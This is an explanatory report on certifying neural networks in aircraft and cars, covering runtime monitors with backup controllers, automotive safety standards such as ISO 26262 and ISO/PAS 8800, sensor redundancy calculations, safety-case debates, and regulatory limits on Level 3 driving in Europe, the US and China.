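The monitor can work even if nobody understands why the network made a mistake. Cofer (2023) reports that a proof tool found an unintended behaviour in a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which did not turn the aircraft away when oncoming traffic reached the minimum distance. A monitor that measured distance and closing speed could respond to this danger even if nobody had discovered the flaw.

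Suppose the network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to deal with one such command in a million. If these failures are unrelated, the combined rate is:

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour

This meets the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. A developer can demonstrate the network's share with about 3,000 failure-free hours. The monitor, the switch and the backup must supply the rest of the required reliability and reach the assurance level the safety assessment sets. If they are conventional software, engineers can use DO-178C. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to restrict the learned controller's authority, not to make the controller fully verifiable.

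Using monitors and backup functions can also save money. According to ASTM, a designer can use car components or commercial software whose source code is unavailable, and can upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. By contrast, retraining a network under EASA's learning assurance process means repeating most of the work.

Regulators have not fully accepted the argument. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, one of them an FAA engineer, explained the reasoning behind the standard's revision, but according to the standard, no accepted guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions. EASA gives a network no credit for the checking software around it, so in Europe a monitor can make a system safer but cannot make a network acceptable for a DAL B function.

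### What the monitor and backup need

The designer has to define safety in terms that the monitor can measure. This is easy for a minimum altitude, but much harder for a rule such as "only land on runways", because the monitor would have to recognise a runway.

The backup also needs enough time to act. If the drone is descending at 10 metres per second, and the monitor and switch take one second to respond, it loses 10 metres before the backup takes over. If the backup can reduce the rate of descent by 2.5 metres per second each second, levelling off takes another 20 metres. To keep the drone above 100 metres, the trigger threshold must therefore be at least 130 metres, or higher if the altimeter may be wrong. At 20 metres per second, the drone loses 100 metres in total before it levels off, so the threshold rises to 200 metres.

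A fixed threshold has to allow for the fastest descent, so it keeps a slowly descending drone out of airspace it could safely use. F3269 permits the threshold to vary with conditions, but warns that a changing threshold may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

Finally, F3269 allows the arrangement only where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can recover from it. If the drone's monitor works in all weather but its backup autopilot cannot handle strong winds, the drone has to stay out of strong winds, even if the network handles them well.

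Engineers usually verify the backup in advance, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative in which the system keeps its most recently computed safe path ready. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Such a proof still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

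A taxiing aircraft can usually stop if its guidance fails, but one that has just touched down still has to steer. In the runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues studied, the flight computer must signal a failure if its three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. At six cycles per second, an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second would travel 100 metres before the signal, and something else would then have to steer it.

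### What a stricter threshold costs

The system can only do what the monitor allows. If the monitor sets a drone's minimum altitude at 130 metres, the network can't fly it down to 120 metres to photograph a bridge, even when that would be safe. A monitor that relies on uncertain evidence will also raise false alarms.

A hypothetical network guides an aircraft for 10,000 hours and makes a dangerous error in 10 of them. Each time the monitor raises an alarm, a less capable backup replaces the network for an hour. The rates below are invented to show the trade-off.

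| Threshold | Dangerous errors missed | Safe hours with a false alarm | Expected undetected errors | Hours lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20% | 0.5% | 2 | 50 |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | 0.5 | 300 |
| Strict | 1% | 15% | 0.1 | 1,500 |

Tightening the monitor's threshold from loose to medium loses about 170 hours of use for each undetected error avoided, and tightening it from medium to strict loses 3,000. At the strict setting there are about 150 false alarms for every real one, so operators might start to ignore the alarm or switch the monitor off.

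Whether the strict threshold is worthwhile depends on the backup. A false alarm does little harm if pilots can land with their ordinary instruments, but it creates a new danger if the backup is an emergency landing.

Under F3269, designers are to set their own acceptable false-alarm rate. Some designs try to reduce the capability lost when the backup takes over. In Neural Simplex, which *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes, the safe controller sends limited information to the complex controller so that the complex controller triggers the backup less often.

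### Landing guidance from a camera

The FAA and Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the traffic detector, spent a year studying a system that guides small aircraft towards a runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. A camera takes six pictures a second, and a neural network finds the runway in each one. Four more networks each estimate the runway's shape in a small section of the picture. Conventional software combines their estimates with the runway's known width to calculate the aircraft's position.

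Each of the four networks also estimates its own uncertainty. The monitor combines these estimates with the disagreement among the networks and rejects a picture if the resulting score exceeds a threshold. The main danger at this stage is a picture that the first network has wrongly identified as a runway.

The table shows the effect of three thresholds, calculated from the report's precision and recall figures. Those figures make sense only if accepted runway pictures count as correct results, although the report's text defines the terms the other way round.

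| Threshold | Runway pictures accepted, out of 1,000 | Other pictures accepted along with them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 953 | 9 |
| 0.66 | 964 | 14 |
| 1.06 | 991 | 140 |

Loosening the threshold from 0.60 to 1.06 makes the monitor accept 38 more runway pictures, but also 131 more non-runway pictures. Balduzzi and colleagues chose 0.66, which maximises precision multiplied by recall. This was reasonable for an experiment, but the formula does not account for following a false runway usually being worse than losing guidance for a moment. The examples of wrongly rejected pictures showed runways that were hard to see, very far away or very close, so a stricter monitor shortens the part of the approach in which the system can help.

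In March 2021 the team flew eighteen approaches in Florida in a modified Cessna 182, with FAA staff on board. This monitor was unfinished and switched off, so the flights tested the guidance more than its safeguards. On the first approach, the guidance mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS path.

On two approaches to an airport that was not in the training data, the system detected several runways and could not lock on to the right one. It determined that its position estimate was too uncertain and gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like a runway. On the second flight, a slightly wrong runway width in the database made it underestimate distance and height. A monitor that checked only for unusual images would not have caught this error, because the images were normal.

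With no pilot involved, the hazard assessment rates both detected wrong guidance and false alarms as minor, provided the aircraft can land another way. Because undetected wrong guidance is catastrophic, the monitoring function needs DAL A. The landing guidance also needs DAL A, so in this analysis the monitor does not lower the level of the function it protects.

That would be hard to achieve with a monitor whose score comes from the networks it checks. The design also includes conventional checks of brightness, contrast and rough position, which do not depend on the networks.

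### Steering along a taxiway

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet uses camera pictures to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centre line.

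Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested a version of the network on 11,108 pictures. The network's average errors were about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. When they grouped headings into three classes, the network chose the right class for 70% of the pictures.

One system has a guard that accepts a picture only if the neural network's processing of it follows certain rules extracted from the network. The network was expected to be more accurate on accepted pictures. The guard accepted 9,125 pictures and rejected the other 17.9%. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of consecutive rejections it stops or enters another safe state.

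The model treats rejections as independent. If the aircraft stops after three rejections in a row, the chance of at least one stop during 100 position updates is 1 − (1 − 0.179³)¹⁰⁰, or about 44%. Stopping only after five reduces the chance to about 2%, but the aircraft may then roll further without a new position estimate. The 2% is probably too low, because glare that spoils one picture will often spoil the next.

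Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a fuller demonstration by Collins Aerospace, which followed the 2017 edition of F3269 and used several different monitors. Collins Aerospace reports that when the engineers simulated a defect in Boeing's learned component, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) adds that engineers should ideally use formal methods to verify that the architecture allows only safe behaviour. That is difficult if the monitor and backup also have to interpret camera images, because they may then be as hard to assure as the network.

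### A safe distance for cars

Cars need a safe region that software can calculate in traffic. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, proposed one in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), consists of rules for following distance, side clearance, right of way and obstructed views. A learned or conventional planner can propose any manoeuvre that satisfies these rules.

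The following distance must be enough for a car to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at a during that time, and then it brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at no more than B.

If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the required distance is 83 metres, or almost three seconds of driving. Many drivers follow more closely, so other cars will often move into the gap and force the automated car to slow down. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the distance falls to 42 metres. Cautious assumptions about braking therefore make the car take up more road and its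 trips take longer, even when the planner drives well.

RSS aims to prevent the automated car from causing a crash. It cannot stop another driver from running into it.

### Learned and conventional drivers in one car

Some recent cars run two complete driving systems in parallel. One example is the software NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which the company described in January 2026. An end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a driving path, does most of the driving, and a conventional system serves as a safeguard. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that an evaluator switches control to the conventional system when its confidence in the learned one is too low. The driver supervises the CLA's system and is therefore a further backup.

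Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. In December 2025, the company described a large learned model that plans the car's path and a separate onboard layer that checks that path. The model also produces an explicit description of the road and other road users, which the checking layer can use. A network that produced only steering commands would be harder to check.

Neither company reports in its account how often the safeguard overrides the learned driver or how many of those interventions were unnecessary, so the loss of performance is unknown. Both companies have kept the learned driver and paid for extra software and computing, so passengers lose something only when the safeguard rejects a manoeuvre that would have been safe. This is a much smaller loss than leaving out the learned driver would cause.

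### When the monitor misses the same obstacle

A monitor can protect people only from dangers it can detect. Suppose the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the car's network, and the network fails to detect a pedestrian. The monitor won't calculate a safe distance to the pedestrian, so the car can pass the monitor's RSS checks and still hit them.

One response is to give the monitor its own sensors. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can show that something solid is 40 metres ahead without identifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* similarly applies the Simplex idea to perception. It notes that copies of a learned component can share the same faults, so different algorithms or types of sensor are more useful than duplicates.

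Mobileye similarly uses one perception system with only cameras and another with radar and lidar. If each made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Testing each system separately would then take far less driving than testing the combination. But heavy rain can affect cameras and lidar together. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting software also applies here, because experiments can't establish independence at such low rates.

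Another approach is to reject pictures unlike the training data, as the runway monitor does, but a network can also be wrong about a picture that looks normal. Paul and colleagues point out that, without other information, it is usually impossible to tell during operation whether the output for a new input is correct. They therefore leave some of the checking to the flight computer, which can compare several sources.

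Monitors and backup functions work best when a separate instrument can measure the danger directly, as an altimeter measures height or radar measures the distance to a lorry. They offer much less protection when safety depends on interpretation, such as reading a temporary road sign or judging whether a child is about to run into the road. Radar can detect the child, but a monitor that braked for every child on the pavement would make the car almost unusable near a school.

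## What the car safety standards ask of learned components

When no monitor can interpret a scene better than the network, the developer has to show that the network itself is good enough. Car makers do this mainly by following voluntary standards, mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Several of these standards apply to a network that detects pedestrians, because each covers a different way the car could hurt somebody.

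### Faults and the ASIL scale

ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) deals with faults in electronics and software, such as a memory error that makes a car brake for no reason. Engineers rate each dangerous event by how severe the harm could be (severity, S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the event could happen (exposure, E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the most demanding.

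*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) prints the table engineers use, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, which means ordinary good practice is enough.

The controllability rating can greatly reduce the evidence needed for a network when the driver is paying attention. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, give the example of a lane-keeping system. No driver could correct a violent swerve, so preventing one needs ASIL D, but a simple limit on steering force can do that without interpreting any images. The remaining failure is a gentle drift out of the lane, which the driver can correct, so this part usually gets QM.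 One failure every 1,000 hours might then be acceptable, and the maker can demonstrate that rate on the road. Aviation allows about the same rate for failures with minor effects.

ISO 26262 recommends methods for programming, checking and testing software that has an ASIL. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) assessed the 34 methods in the 2011 edition that apply to individual software units. About 40% of them do not apply to machine learning, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, work for any component.

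In a follow-up paper, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki traced the problem to two causes that aviation shares. One is that nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. "Two legs, two arms and a head, standing up" leaves out a person in a wheelchair, and "less than eight feet tall" excludes very little. Without a specification, developers can't use about half of the standard's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends them. The other cause is that people cannot interpret the model. If that were the only problem, developers could still use nearly all the testing methods, but only about a quarter of the verification methods, which include inspecting the code.

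Werling and colleagues see a more basic conflict. ISO 26262 calls for developers to fix every error they find, but a pedestrian detector will always miss somebody in a long enough test.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. A neural network that misses a pedestrian in a camera image because of low sun may have no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the system too much.

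The developer looks for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, tests the car in those conditions, and then searches for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. If too much risk remains, the developer has to change the function and repeat the process. The change may be a better network, another sensor or a narrower range of use. Werling and colleagues illustrate the process with a hypothetical case in which engineers find that automatic lane changes would need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors can realistically achieve, so they advise leaving the function out. This would be a clear capability cost.

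ISO 21448 also applies to some networks that ISO 26262 rates QM. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A network wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, and the driver accepts the offer to go hands-free. ISO 26262 rates this event QM because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires the developer to assess the remaining risk, because the error could injure someone and the driver might not prevent it.

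Developers can judge that risk by several principles. They can show that the system is at least as good as what it replaces, that it prevents more harm than it causes (a "positive risk balance"), or that reducing the risk further would not be reasonably practicable. They can also compare the added risk with people's natural death rate. These principles can lead to different risk limits for the same car.

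### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024 ISO published a specification for AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it adapts the two older standards to AI and helps developers argue, for each project, that there is an "absence of unreasonable risk". This phrase sets no number, unlike aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so developers also have to argue for what level of risk is reasonable.

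The work begins with safety requirements for the AI system. Abbaspour and colleagues show how to derive them for the network that decides whether the car is on a suitable road. They start with a general requirement to use several kinds of sensor and derive measurable requirements from it. The network must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within a tenth of a second. If tests show that the risk is still too high, the developer might raise the confidence threshold to 0.85. Drivers would then have to take over more often, including on roads where the system would have worked safely.

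These numbers are only illustrative, and two of them set very different limits on errors. The network computes its confidence at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other requirement allows only one.

The developer also chooses an architecture, which may include redundant sensors. Every safety requirement is linked to requirements for the data, much as DO-178C links requirements to code. If the network must detect pedestrians of any size, for example, the data must include children. After release, the developer monitors the system on the road, and any modified version needs approval again before use.

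This evidence supports an assurance argument for the AI, and that argument becomes part of the vehicle's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO says it could not set detailed requirements because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly.

Werling and colleagues point out two gaps in the document. Its recommended methods do not become stricter as the ASIL rises, although that is the purpose of an ASIL. It also assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the network, which they consider the hardest step for a car that drives without supervision.

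ISO may fill some of these gaps. In February 2026 it decided to revise the document, and in March it abandoned an earlier plan for a second part in the same format. In October it registered two projects for full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts may add requirements for specific methods such as machine learning. The German standards body DIN also lists two supporting reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), on which work began in June.

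Two further documents extend the safety argument from the network to the whole automated vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, which *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) dates to 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the maker cannot argue that an attentive driver would have corrected the network's mistakes. It requires a full safety case, an independent assessment, and measurements after release that could show the case to be wrong. It lists many subjects the safety case must address but sets no maximum crash rate.

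### Setting an error rate for a pedestrian detector

The framework that Werling and colleagues describe was the basis for BMW's first Level 3 system. On the car industry's scale from 0 to 5, Level 3 means that drivers may look away from the road but must take over on request. The framework works backwards from an acceptable rate of injury:

injuries per hour = situations per hour × P(system fails) × P(collision) × P(injury)

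In one example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. If the system does not react, a collision is certain, and a tenth of such collisions are fatal. The engineers allow this situation to cause one fatal accident in a billion hours, a tenth of the total rate they assume for human drivers. The system may therefore fail to react once in two million encounters (10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1)). The same calculation works for a pedestrian in the lane, with different figures for how often this happens and how often the collision is fatal.

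*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK, a research emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Its network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and must be 93% accurate within 80 metres. The team took the 93% from an example in published guidance, then confirmed by experiment that it suited their system. This is a sensible way to find an achievable target, but it does not establish how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

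A separate, stricter requirement is that in 99% of five-picture sequences, the network may miss a pedestrian in no more than one picture. If it missed pedestrians in 7% of pictures, with each miss independent of the others, only about 96% of sequences would pass. To reach 99%, it could miss them in no more than about 3.3% of pictures.

Unnecessary braking is also dangerous, because the car behind may hit the braking car. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can easily brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but has almost no chance of counteracting a sudden emergency stop. This difference could put the ASIL requirement for unnecessary braking two levels above that for a missed pedestrian of equal severity and exposure. Developers therefore have a reason to make a driver-supervised system brake less readily, even though it will miss more pedestrians.

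### How radar and lidar lower the demand

SMIRK's network examines only objects that radar has already detected and that the car would hit within four seconds. The car therefore does not brake for a shadow that the network would mistake for a person, because the radar detects nothing solid there. But the radar check does not reduce the number of missed pedestrians, since the radar and the network must both detect a person before the car brakes. If the radar missed 1% of pedestrians and the network independently missed 7%, the system would miss about 8%.

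Werling and colleagues reduce both kinds of error by having a camera, a lidar and a radar vote. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In their example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people in 1,000 test encounters. To allow for the limited data, the engineers add one to the number of misses and two to the number of encounters. This gives miss rates of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which they call p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same person is:

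p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The engineers would need about 90,000 encounters without a failure to get the same estimate by testing the whole system. For the stricter target of one failure in two million, each sensor could miss about one person in 2,450. The engineers could support that rate with about 2,450 encounters in which no sensor missed anyone.

As with Mobileye's two perception systems, this saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and Werling and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they do. Radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, so both may miss a person who is standing still. Suppose a shared cause made two sensors fail together in one encounter out of 10,000. The system would then fail about ten times as often as calculated, but 1,000 test encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such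 case.

The framework therefore calls for training the networks on separate data and testing rare situations on a track. Engineers also model conditions that affect several parts of the car at once. Rain, for example, reduces how far away the sensors can detect people and increases the car's stopping distance.

Redundancy lowers the error rate each network has to achieve, but not necessarily its Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Werling and colleagues read ISO 26262 as letting a developer lower the level of redundant parts only if each part could meet the safety requirement alone. None of the three sensors could do so, so each keeps the original level. EASA similarly gives a network no credit for the software around it. Redundancy mostly costs money, for extra sensors and computing, and the car keeps the function.

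### Justifying the errors that remain

Even this system will eventually fail to detect someone. Werling and colleagues accept the remaining errors if, at each level of severity, the automated car injures fewer people than human drivers do, by a safety margin. They exclude collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

In their example, human drivers have 140 severe and 10 fatal accidents in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour together. Each danger, such as a falling tree or a missed pedestrian, gets its own share of the total risk that this rate allows. A tree falling between the car and the vehicle ahead would cause about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the car did nothing, which is 0.4% of the human rate. The engineers accept that risk without adding protection.

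Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, has argued that a better average is not enough, because a system can reduce total injuries while moving some of the risk onto people who gain nothing from it, such as pedestrians. Suppose 15 of the 150 severe and fatal accidents in a billion hours involve pedestrians. An automated car with 75 such accidents in the same number of hours, 30 of them involving pedestrians, would halve the total but double the accidents involving pedestrians. A maker would need a separate limit on pedestrian accidents to rule this out.

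### Whether the standards exclude any design

None of these standards bans any type of model. ISO says its AI document is "not restricted to specific AI methods or specific vehicle functions". The standards also have no equivalent of aviation's limit at DAL C, so a car maker may use a network at ASIL D if it can make a safety case for it.

The closest the standards came to prohibiting neural networks was ISO 26262's list of software methods, many of which developers cannot apply to a network. Salay and colleagues wanted to replace the list with rules suited to machine learning, including some restrictions. In 2017 they advised against allowing end-to-end networks, such as the one in today's Mercedes-Benz CLA, because these networks have no stable parts to examine separately. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers use machine learning only where conventional programming could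 not do the job. Developers would then use conventional software to detect any obstacle within ten metres, but could use a network to recognise a pedestrian.

ISO wrote guidance that covers AI of any kind, and researchers are now trying to build safety arguments for designs already in development. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes arguments for vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in vehicles, partly because such models can respond too slowly. These gaps make a safety case harder to write, but the standards do not forbid the models.

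The standards are not legally binding by themselves either. The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 carried ISO's usual notice that national regulations may come to refer to such documents. Approval rules for automated vehicles are binding where they exist, and they can require similar evidence. A maker that ignores a recognised standard may also find it harder to defend itself in court after a crash. But the standards themselves require a maker that follows them to give reasons for its design, and they leave it a great deal of freedom over which reasons to give. They therefore do not limit cars to designs that can be assured.

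### The case for flexible arguments, and the case against

This freedom makes sense because no committee could list every combination of children, animals, roadworks and badly parked lorries that a car might meet on an open road. Fixed methods also go out of date, as the rule about variable names did, and can stop developers from using better ones. Werling and colleagues needed statistical methods that the older standards barely describe. Salay and colleagues therefore recommended that ISO state the purpose of each method and let developers find a suitable way to achieve it.

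Critics reply that a developer who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has made this objection to safety cases in general. The best-known example is the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed fourteen people. A safety case for the Nimrod had recently been completed. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers in its design.

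Car makers have the same incentive, and usually much more money at stake once a design is finished. Safety arguments also take a lot of work to check. SMIRK's safety case needed 34 items of evidence for a system that works on rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that templates for such arguments may not scale to vehicles with many learned components, because engineers have to fill them in and check them by hand.

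Koopman would keep the safety case but make it harder to write one that merely defends the product. This is why UL 4600 requires independent assessors and continued measurement after release. It also helps if the maker sets its limits before it knows the test results. BMW's framework does this in part. Product managers and developers agree on the acceptable total risk at the start, but may later move shares of it from one danger to another, depending on how well the system performs. If the car is worse than expected at detecting pedestrians and better at avoiding lorries, the risk limit for pedestrians can rise as long as the total stays the same.

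## Speed, weather and road limits on self-driving cars, and what the market chose

The voluntary standards let a car maker argue for almost any design. In Europe, though, a system that lets drivers stop watching the road also needs approval, and the approvals so far cover only a small part of ordinary driving. While such a system is on, nobody in the car is checking for its mistakes. RDW's *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority, describes a step from driver assistance, where the driver is ultimately responsible, towards automated driving, where the manufacturer is. To take that step, makers have accepted a narrow operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the system is designed to operate.

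### From 60 to 130 km/h

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, was the first binding international rule for Level 3 driving, according to Driving Vision News. It took effect on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The original version let a car drive itself in a single lane at up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The system was therefore mainly useful in motorway traffic jams.

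Under these limits, the car's neural networks don't have to handle most of the situations that are hard to interpret, such as a cyclist at a junction or a child between parked cars. The speed cap also reduces how far ahead the car has to detect things. If a car responds in half a second and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 148 metres from 130 km/h. An object 148 metres away covers about a seventeenth as many pixels in a camera image as it would at 36 metres.

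When the system reaches the edge of its ODD, it signals the driver to take over, and the driver normally has ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. In that time, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The car has to handle anything that happens over that distance, so the maker needs evidence that it can.

Germany proposed a limit of 130 km/h in 2020, before the regulation was in force, along with rules for automatic lane changes. Most delegations that commented were fairly supportive, according to the session record published by GlobalAutoRegs. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was already revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. The higher limit and the lane-change rules both took effect on 4 January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). The restriction to motorway-like roads remained.

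Since then, manufacturers in Europe have been free to seek approval for cars that drive themselves at normal motorway speed. If a product is limited to a lower speed, that limit now comes from the technology, the evidence or the cost rather than the regulation.

### The rise and withdrawal of Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, limited to 60 km/h. It later raised the limit there to 95 km/h, but S&P Global (2026) describes the system as still constrained by conditions and geography.

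The American version of Drive Pilot was more restricted, although no federal standard required this. It arrived in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and was the first system in the United States to let drivers of private cars take their eyes off the road, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). It also needed another vehicle to follow, according to EVMagz. Following another vehicle makes the task easier, because a car that has just driven safely along the lane is good evidence that the lane is clear.

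Buyers paid for the hardware, including lidar, and then $2,500 a year to use the system. Someone who commuted in the dark, or on a highway where traffic usually flowed freely, would have got almost no use out of it.

In January 2026 Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class. The German newspaper Handelsblatt, cited by EVMagz, attributed the decision to high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. Company representatives told WardsAuto that in the US the car would instead get a "Level 2++" system, an industry nickname for driver-supervised systems that handle city streets as well as motorways. According to Particle News' *Mercedes-Benz Pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, Refocuses on City-Capable Level 2 Assist*, the replacement has no lidar and costs $3,950 for three years on the smaller CLA. That is about $1,300 a year, roughly half the price of the Drive Pilot subscription.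 The replacement works in many more places but requires the driver's constant attention. According to Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, the new S-Class, like the CLA, runs learned and conventional driving software in parallel.

Other carmakers made similar decisions. S&P Global reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in the 2026 revision of the 7 Series. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025 because of the cost, the complexity of validation and limited consumer interest. Validation means showing that the system is safe enough, so the difficulty of assurance was one of the reasons, at least for Stellantis.

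None of these accounts gives the number of people who bought Drive Pilot, so the evidence for weak demand is what the makers say about it. Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), the limit in Regulation 157, and is testing driverless S-Class prototypes in Abu Dhabi.

### China's first permits

China approved its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, as the European and American systems were about to disappear. TechNode's *China grants market access to its first batch of L3 autonomous driving* (2025) describes one model for congested city expressways and another for highway driving. The industry ministry set limits close to those of the original Regulation 157.

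| System | Top speed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, original version | 60 km/h | One lane, motorway-like roads |
| Regulation 157 since 2023 | 130 km/h | Motorway-like roads, lane changes allowed |
| Drive Pilot, Germany | 95 km/h | Motorways, restricted conditions |
| Drive Pilot, United States | 64 km/h | Parts of two states, clear daylight, a vehicle ahead |
| Changan Deepal SL03, China | 50 km/h | One lane, congested traffic, named roads in Chongqing |
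| Arcfox Alpha S, China | 80 km/h | One lane, highways and urban expressways, pilot in Beijing |

The Changan car may drive itself only on designated roads such as Chongqing's Inner Ring Expressway, according to *China approves first L3 autonomous passenger cars for limited public deployment* (Monika, 2025). Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* reports that Changan developed its own system, while Arcfox uses one from Huawei. Beijing initially issued licence plates for only three Arcfox cars, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*.

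The two speed limits differ by 30 km/h, which suggests that the ministry considered each application separately. In China the authority specifies the roads in the permit, whereas in California and Nevada Mercedes proposed where its system would work and the states approved the proposal. In both cases, the cars can do less when the driver is allowed to look away.

### Tesla and the supervising driver

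Tesla's system, long sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD), drives on city streets, country roads and motorways. Since 2024 it has been largely an end-to-end neural network, and the cars have cameras but no lidar to check the network against. The driver remains responsible throughout and is the main safeguard.

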